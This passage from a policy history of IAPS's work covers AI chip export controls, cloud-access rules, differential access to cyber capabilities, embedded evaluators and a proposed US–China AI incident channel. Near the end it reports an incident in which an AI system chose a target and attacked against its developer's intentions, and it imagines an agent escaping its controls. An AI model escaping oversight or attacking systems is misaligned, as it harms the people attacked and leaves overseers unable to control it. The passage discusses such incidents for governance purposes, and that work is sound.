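- **Cost and usefulness.** Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American firm or an intermediary with ties to China.

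Any such scheme would need Nvidia's cooperation. In August 2025, the company publicly rejected built-in "kill switches" and backdoors, saying hackers could exploit them. That December it described optional software that would let customers monitor their own chips, including their location. Smugglers have no reason to install optional software, so it does little for enforcement.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed outside assessment in October 2026. Its researchers compared five kinds of check, from visits and video inspections to geolocation, by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in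 any of them. But CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal timing has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET recommended keeping physical inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up leads. The assessment supports IAPS's view that signal timing is practical, but as a way to direct a small number of inspectors rather than replace them.

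### Renting chips abroad

Location checks do not prevent a Chinese company from legally renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The controls covered the movement of hardware and code, and a customer who sends work to a distant data centre receives neither.

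Chinese companies made heavy use of this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their most advanced models. BIS could already attach cloud-use conditions to its export licences but historically had not. American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers' identities, according to CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026).

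One argument for allowing some renting is that a cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, as Grunewald and Aird noted in 2023, while a chip sold to China can't be taken back. But a developer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

*Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework* recommends that BIS publish a rule on cloud computing and proposes a framework for escalating the policy response. Another IAPS report, *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, calls for a ban on remote access to controlled chips.

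The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

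The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips a leading developer used in 2023. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, the rule adds linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites that operate as one.

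The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Grunewald and Aird's 2023 list of likely smuggling routes included all of these countries except Brazil, and they recommended licences for key third countries.

BIS issued a cloud rule, in substance what IAPS had recommended, but did not impose the prohibition that IAPS also wanted. The rule set one threshold from the start, whereas an escalation framework implies gradual tightening. The resemblance is weak evidence that IAPS influenced the rule, because many others were pressing for action. By August 2026 BIS was already studying how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US reviews China's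 remote access to Nvidia chips*). Dille (2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting and directing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*).

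It is too early to judge the results. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule. Enforcement will depend on what data centres know about who really owns their customers, and shell companies can hide this from cloud providers as well as from chip distributors.

### Bills in Congress and sales of the H200

Proposed legislation would give parts of this policy a firmer legal basis. The Chip Security Act would require location verification and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Tavenner still described it as proposed on 30 October 2026. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in April 2025, would reward people who report export violations. CNAS backed the idea in June 2025, while the bill was pending.

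The Remote Access Security Act, the proposal that has gone furthest, would authorise controls on remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late June, supporters were still urging Congress to pass it, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule works through the export and transfer of chips to overseas data centres, so the bill still matters for chips that never leave the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies are probably renting some of those too.

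The day after the House vote, BIS loosened its controls on direct sales to China by allowing case-by-case licensing for Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. The November rule's summary lists no change to this policy. IAPS wants the government to limit such licences.

### Whether the controls work

Critics argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. In their view, selling American chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software, and takes revenue from Chinese suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports enforcement but accepts that broad restrictions drive demand for Chinese alternatives.

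The best reply is that in July 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and the Chinese government then restricted imports of it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips. If China will pursue self-sufficiency either way, selling it chips gives up a temporary advantage for little in return. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the original controls may have strengthened China's determination, and relaxing them three years later wouldn't necessarily undo that.

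Chinese chips had not replaced American ones for training by 2025. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China and whose hardware was publicly known, but only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that the controls targeted something China needed and that American chips were still reaching its developers, legally or otherwise.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. This implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, and would have had nearer 6% without smuggling. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and they don't measure how many chips China would have bought if the United States had never restricted them.

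## National security and US–China incident reporting, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 IAPS renamed its three research areas. Frontier Security replaced Policy and Standards, which had combined the company and regulation teams a year earlier. Compute governance became Compute Policy, and international governance became International Strategy.

The change probably came between March and July. IAPS's *Research and News* index, which already included work from after mid-March, listed 17 items under Policy and Standards and one under Frontier Security. By late July the institute was recruiting under the new names. *Senior Research Manager*, an IAPS job advertisement that closed on 31 July, offered posts in Frontier Security and Compute Policy. *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is hiring* (Arpacı, 2025), a recruiter's email of 28 July, named all three teams.

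IAPS also changed its mission, which in 2023 was to reduce the risks of frontier AI. It now says it helps policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities" where AI, national security and geopolitics meet. Its Frontier Security work covers cyberattacks and autonomous systems, research on making AI secure and reliable, and preparation for AI-powered threats. That list does not include the 2023 question of how to set up an agency to regulate advanced AI.

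IAPS still addresses its older concerns. Its current mission includes "potential AGI and superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities, and an IAPS paper on strategic visions for AI governance covers takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group.

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) combines the new language with the old concerns. IAPS sent it on 14 March 2025 to the White House science office, which was collecting advice for President Trump's AI Action Plan. The submission has three goals: to build trust in American AI, deny foreign adversaries advanced computing technology, and prepare for changing capabilities. IAPS wrote that it shared the president's view of AI as an opportunity, and warned that Chinese developers were only about six months behind.

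Much of the detailed advice was familiar, including a study of location checks for chips and procedures for reporting dangerous capabilities. The advice also included testing AI models for deception and scheming, as part of measuring capabilities relevant to national security. IAPS was willing to see the government restructure or replace the US AI Safety Institute, as long as some central body kept doing its work.

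The submission presents its advice as a way to meet the administration's stated policy of American AI dominance. In its review of 2025, IAPS observed that policy had moved towards innovation, infrastructure and wider adoption, though it did not connect this with the new team names. These statements suggest that IAPS changed its vocabulary partly so that policymakers in Washington would keep listening to it.

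But some of the shift began before Trump's election. In 2023, Aird recommended more work on governments, and the 2024 disclosure proposal dealt with threats to national security. Jenny Marron, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, joined in October 2024 and later became executive director, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

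### Giving defenders a head start

Coordinated disclosure would have given defenders a warning about a dangerous capability. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 IAPS report, introduced "differential access", under which developers would also give defenders the capability itself, earlier or more fully than likely attackers could get it. The report applies the idea to cybersecurity and offers three approaches, which differ in how tightly the developer controls access.

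Promote Access means spreading a capability widely and encouraging defenders to use it. It suits tools that add little to what attackers can already do, such as one that explains security alerts. Under Manage Access, the developer decides who can use a capability and how much of it they get. That would fit a capability of great value to both attackers and defenders, such as finding unknown flaws in common software. Deny by Default withholds a capability from almost everyone, and would most clearly fit an agent that can carry out a whole cyberattack alone. Even then, IAPS wants developers to favour defenders, perhaps by giving access to a few vetted security teams.

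A capability can also change categories. Once attackers can get it from a freely downloadable model, restricting it elsewhere mostly hinders defenders.

Anthropic tried something close to the strictest approach in April 2026. It judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release and gave a limited group access through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar capabilities by mid-May, according to *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino that IAPS published on 14 May 2026. The memo put China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

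Access restrictions can also fail. Rosen and Covino consider most frontier companies vulnerable to capable state and criminal hackers. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can use the model without the company's permission. A rival can also train its own model on a restricted model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Many defenders cannot make use of the AI models they are given access to. Jam Kraprayoon, an IAPS researcher, pointed out that hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and need tools that fit their daily work as well as access to a model. If a hospital takes a year to test and install such a tool, a seven-month lead ends before the hospital benefits. IAPS therefore wants federal pilots in which AI systems probe the networks of hospitals and public utilities for weaknesses. The pilots might shorten the delay,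 but they would not give hospitals the staff to fix the weaknesses found.

### The 2026 federal proposals

*After Mythos* makes ten proposals to the federal government. Most rely on powers that agencies already have or on companies' consent. The main exception is a proposal about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has the government's main technical expertise on frontier models, but no statute establishes it, so Rosen and Covino asked the White House to work with Congress on a legal mandate and at least $84 million a year in funding.

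About three weeks later, in early June, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials had considered tougher action after companies with early access to Mythos warned of danger to critical infrastructure. The order followed pushback from figures aligned with Silicon Valley. The right-hand column below gives the order's main provisions as Rosen and O'Brien describe them in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*.

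| Proposal in *After Mythos* | Who would do what | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | Pentagon, intelligence agencies and CAISI develop standards for secure data centres; the National Security Agency (NSA) offers companies voluntary threat detection | No matching provision |
| Track foreign AI | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) monitors rivals' chips, models and talent | No matching provision |
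| Automate cyber defence | CISA and the NSA test AI tools on federal networks; Energy Department laboratories work with infrastructure operators | Partly: wider access to tools, and funds for finding flaws |
| Automate safety research | White House seeks voluntary pledges of computing power from companies | No matching provision |
| Share information on AI risks | ODNI becomes the central hub, working with CAISI | Partly: a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws |
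| Test models used only inside companies | CAISI negotiates agreements with developers | Left open |
| Give AI agents identifiers | The White House budget office, ODNI and the Pentagon issue guidance for federal networks | No matching provision |
| Support outside evaluators | Government accredits auditors and funds better tests | Left out: government does its own benchmarking |
| Prepare for AI crises | Government recruits a reserve of cleared experts and a council to convene them | Partly: more cybersecurity hiring |
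| Strengthen CAISI | Congress gives it a mandate and money | No matching provision |

The order's most important mechanism is a voluntary procedure for "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold. A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. This comes close to making differential access a federal procedure, except that companies can decline to take part.

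IAPS welcomed the order and said it advanced several of the memo's recommendations, but its researchers also found large gaps. Theo Bearman wanted the threshold to cover biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities and AI that speeds up AI research, since a benchmark for hacking could miss a model that is dangerous in another way. He also worried that agencies may have to both test a model and use it to strengthen their defences within the same 30 days. Joe O'Brien asked the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release.

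Like IAPS, a proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticised the lack of an outside check. It objected that the same authorities set the standard and decide who meets it, with nobody placed to catch their errors, and that the order set no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposed appointing federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres would preserve secrecy better than IAPS's wider market of accredited auditors, but they would be less independent of the government because they depend on it for funding.

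IAPS later described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and completing an attack against its developer's intentions, and urged Congress to question the whole industry about it. *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy* then called for policies to govern the most powerful systems throughout their life cycle, and for measures to keep America's lead and make the country more resilient. These proposals come closer to the regulatory ambition of 2023 than most of *After Mythos* does. A newer IAPS memo, *Scaling Securely*, focuses on what the executive branch should do within six months in case capabilities suddenly outpace safeguards.

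### Reporting and inspection inside companies

IAPS also returned to its 2023 lab governance agenda, under different names. Its work on deployment corrections had dealt with models already released to customers, but companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025) warned that these internal models might be far ahead of public ones in cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI research. Someone could steal one, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes before any outsider knew it existed.

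The 2026 report *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common standard for reporting these risks under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies would not have to prepare three different reports, and regulators could compare companies more easily. IAPS also wants developers to report regularly on whether they can still monitor their models through the models' written reasoning. In both cases developers supply the evidence about their own conduct, so someone else has to be able to check it.

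One way to do that is to use embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly an employee's access to a company's systems, staff and documents. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of frontier AI companies committed to the idea in September 2026. IAPS argued in *Embedded Evaluators for Frontier AI* that the contracts would determine whether these experts could be a real check, and proposed five contractual foundations for credible work.

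AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses the same problem with a list of conditions. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and their pay should not depend on their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms of work.

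The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced meet some of these conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

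The right to publish also does not oblige a company to act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear procedures for escalating serious findings. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on development decisions. A contract that specifies who must respond to a warning, and by when, would do more to prevent this than one that only protects the evaluator's report.

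### A dialogue modelled on naval talks

The 2023 report on dialogues gave advice on unofficial meetings, but by 2026 IAPS was designing an official channel between Washington and Beijing. The opportunity came after a summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a protocol to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an IAPS researcher suggested a lightweight but formal way to report incidents as a realistic goal for the two governments.

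*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, developed the idea into a proposal for a standing body. The body would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for each country to notify the other, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI that acts in the physical world.

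Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude from it that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit from attending.

The agreement has lasted more than 25 years, but with interruptions. China suspended the talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Clark reported in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* that the talks resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, more than two years after the previous round in December 2021. The South China Morning Post reported another round in Qingdao that November. Officers met again in Shanghai in April 2025, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025), and in Honolulu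 in November 2025.

This record supports the claim that a narrow dialogue can recover from a political crisis, but it does not suggest that the dialogue will be available during one, when an AI incident would be most dangerous. Another weakness of the naval comparison is that a company or government can keep an AI incident secret, so the other side may never learn that there was anything to discuss. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it, and talks can start from that shared event.

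Other analysts doubt that the governments could run such a body well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institution that combines the necessary technical, security and diplomatic skills. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* criticises China for sending foreign ministry officials without technical backgrounds to the talks begun under Biden, and says the United States is repeating the error by putting the Treasury in charge. It supports talks but opposes signing any agreement, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage for inspectors to count.

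MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to an arms-control deal. They would keep export controls off the agenda and pair senior officials with technical experts. The technical subgroups in the IAPS design address the staffing complaint fairly well, and the design's functions require no inspections. But its first task, agreeing on definitions, could be slow if either side thinks the other is writing the categories to suit itself.

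### The notification channel

On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

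Accounts differ on whether the two countries then agreed to set up the system. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit that week without a formal AI agreement. On 3 October, Brown (2026) still described the system as a planned US proposal in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. IAPS, however, wrote its memo on running the channel on the basis that the two countries had agreed to establish one. An agreement in principle without a public text would explain most of the difference.

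The memo *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* sets out a structure that the two governments could quickly put in place to report serious incidents in writing on a standard template. It specifies who should receive the reports and gives examples of incidents that should trigger one. A written report is easier than a phone call to translate accurately and pass to technical staff, and the recipient can see from any blank fields what the sender has not disclosed. The governments need to agree on recipients in advance because a report sent to a trade official at night may not get to anyone who can defend a network.

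The trigger is harder to settle, because reports of routine hacking will flood the channel if it is too low, and officials will wait for certainty while the damage spreads if it is too high. The channel could help most in an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. If an American company's AI agent escaped its controls and attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly that it was not.

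Governments are less likely to report an incident honestly when it would otherwise stay hidden. A report can reveal how capable a country's models are, which systems are weak, or that a company lost control of its technology. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles, although experts they consulted saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses. A government could also send a false report, such as by calling a deliberate attack an accident.

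American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products. Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public, so Beijing might still have the facts. But Washington would have less independent information for checking a Chinese incident report than Beijing would have for checking an American one.
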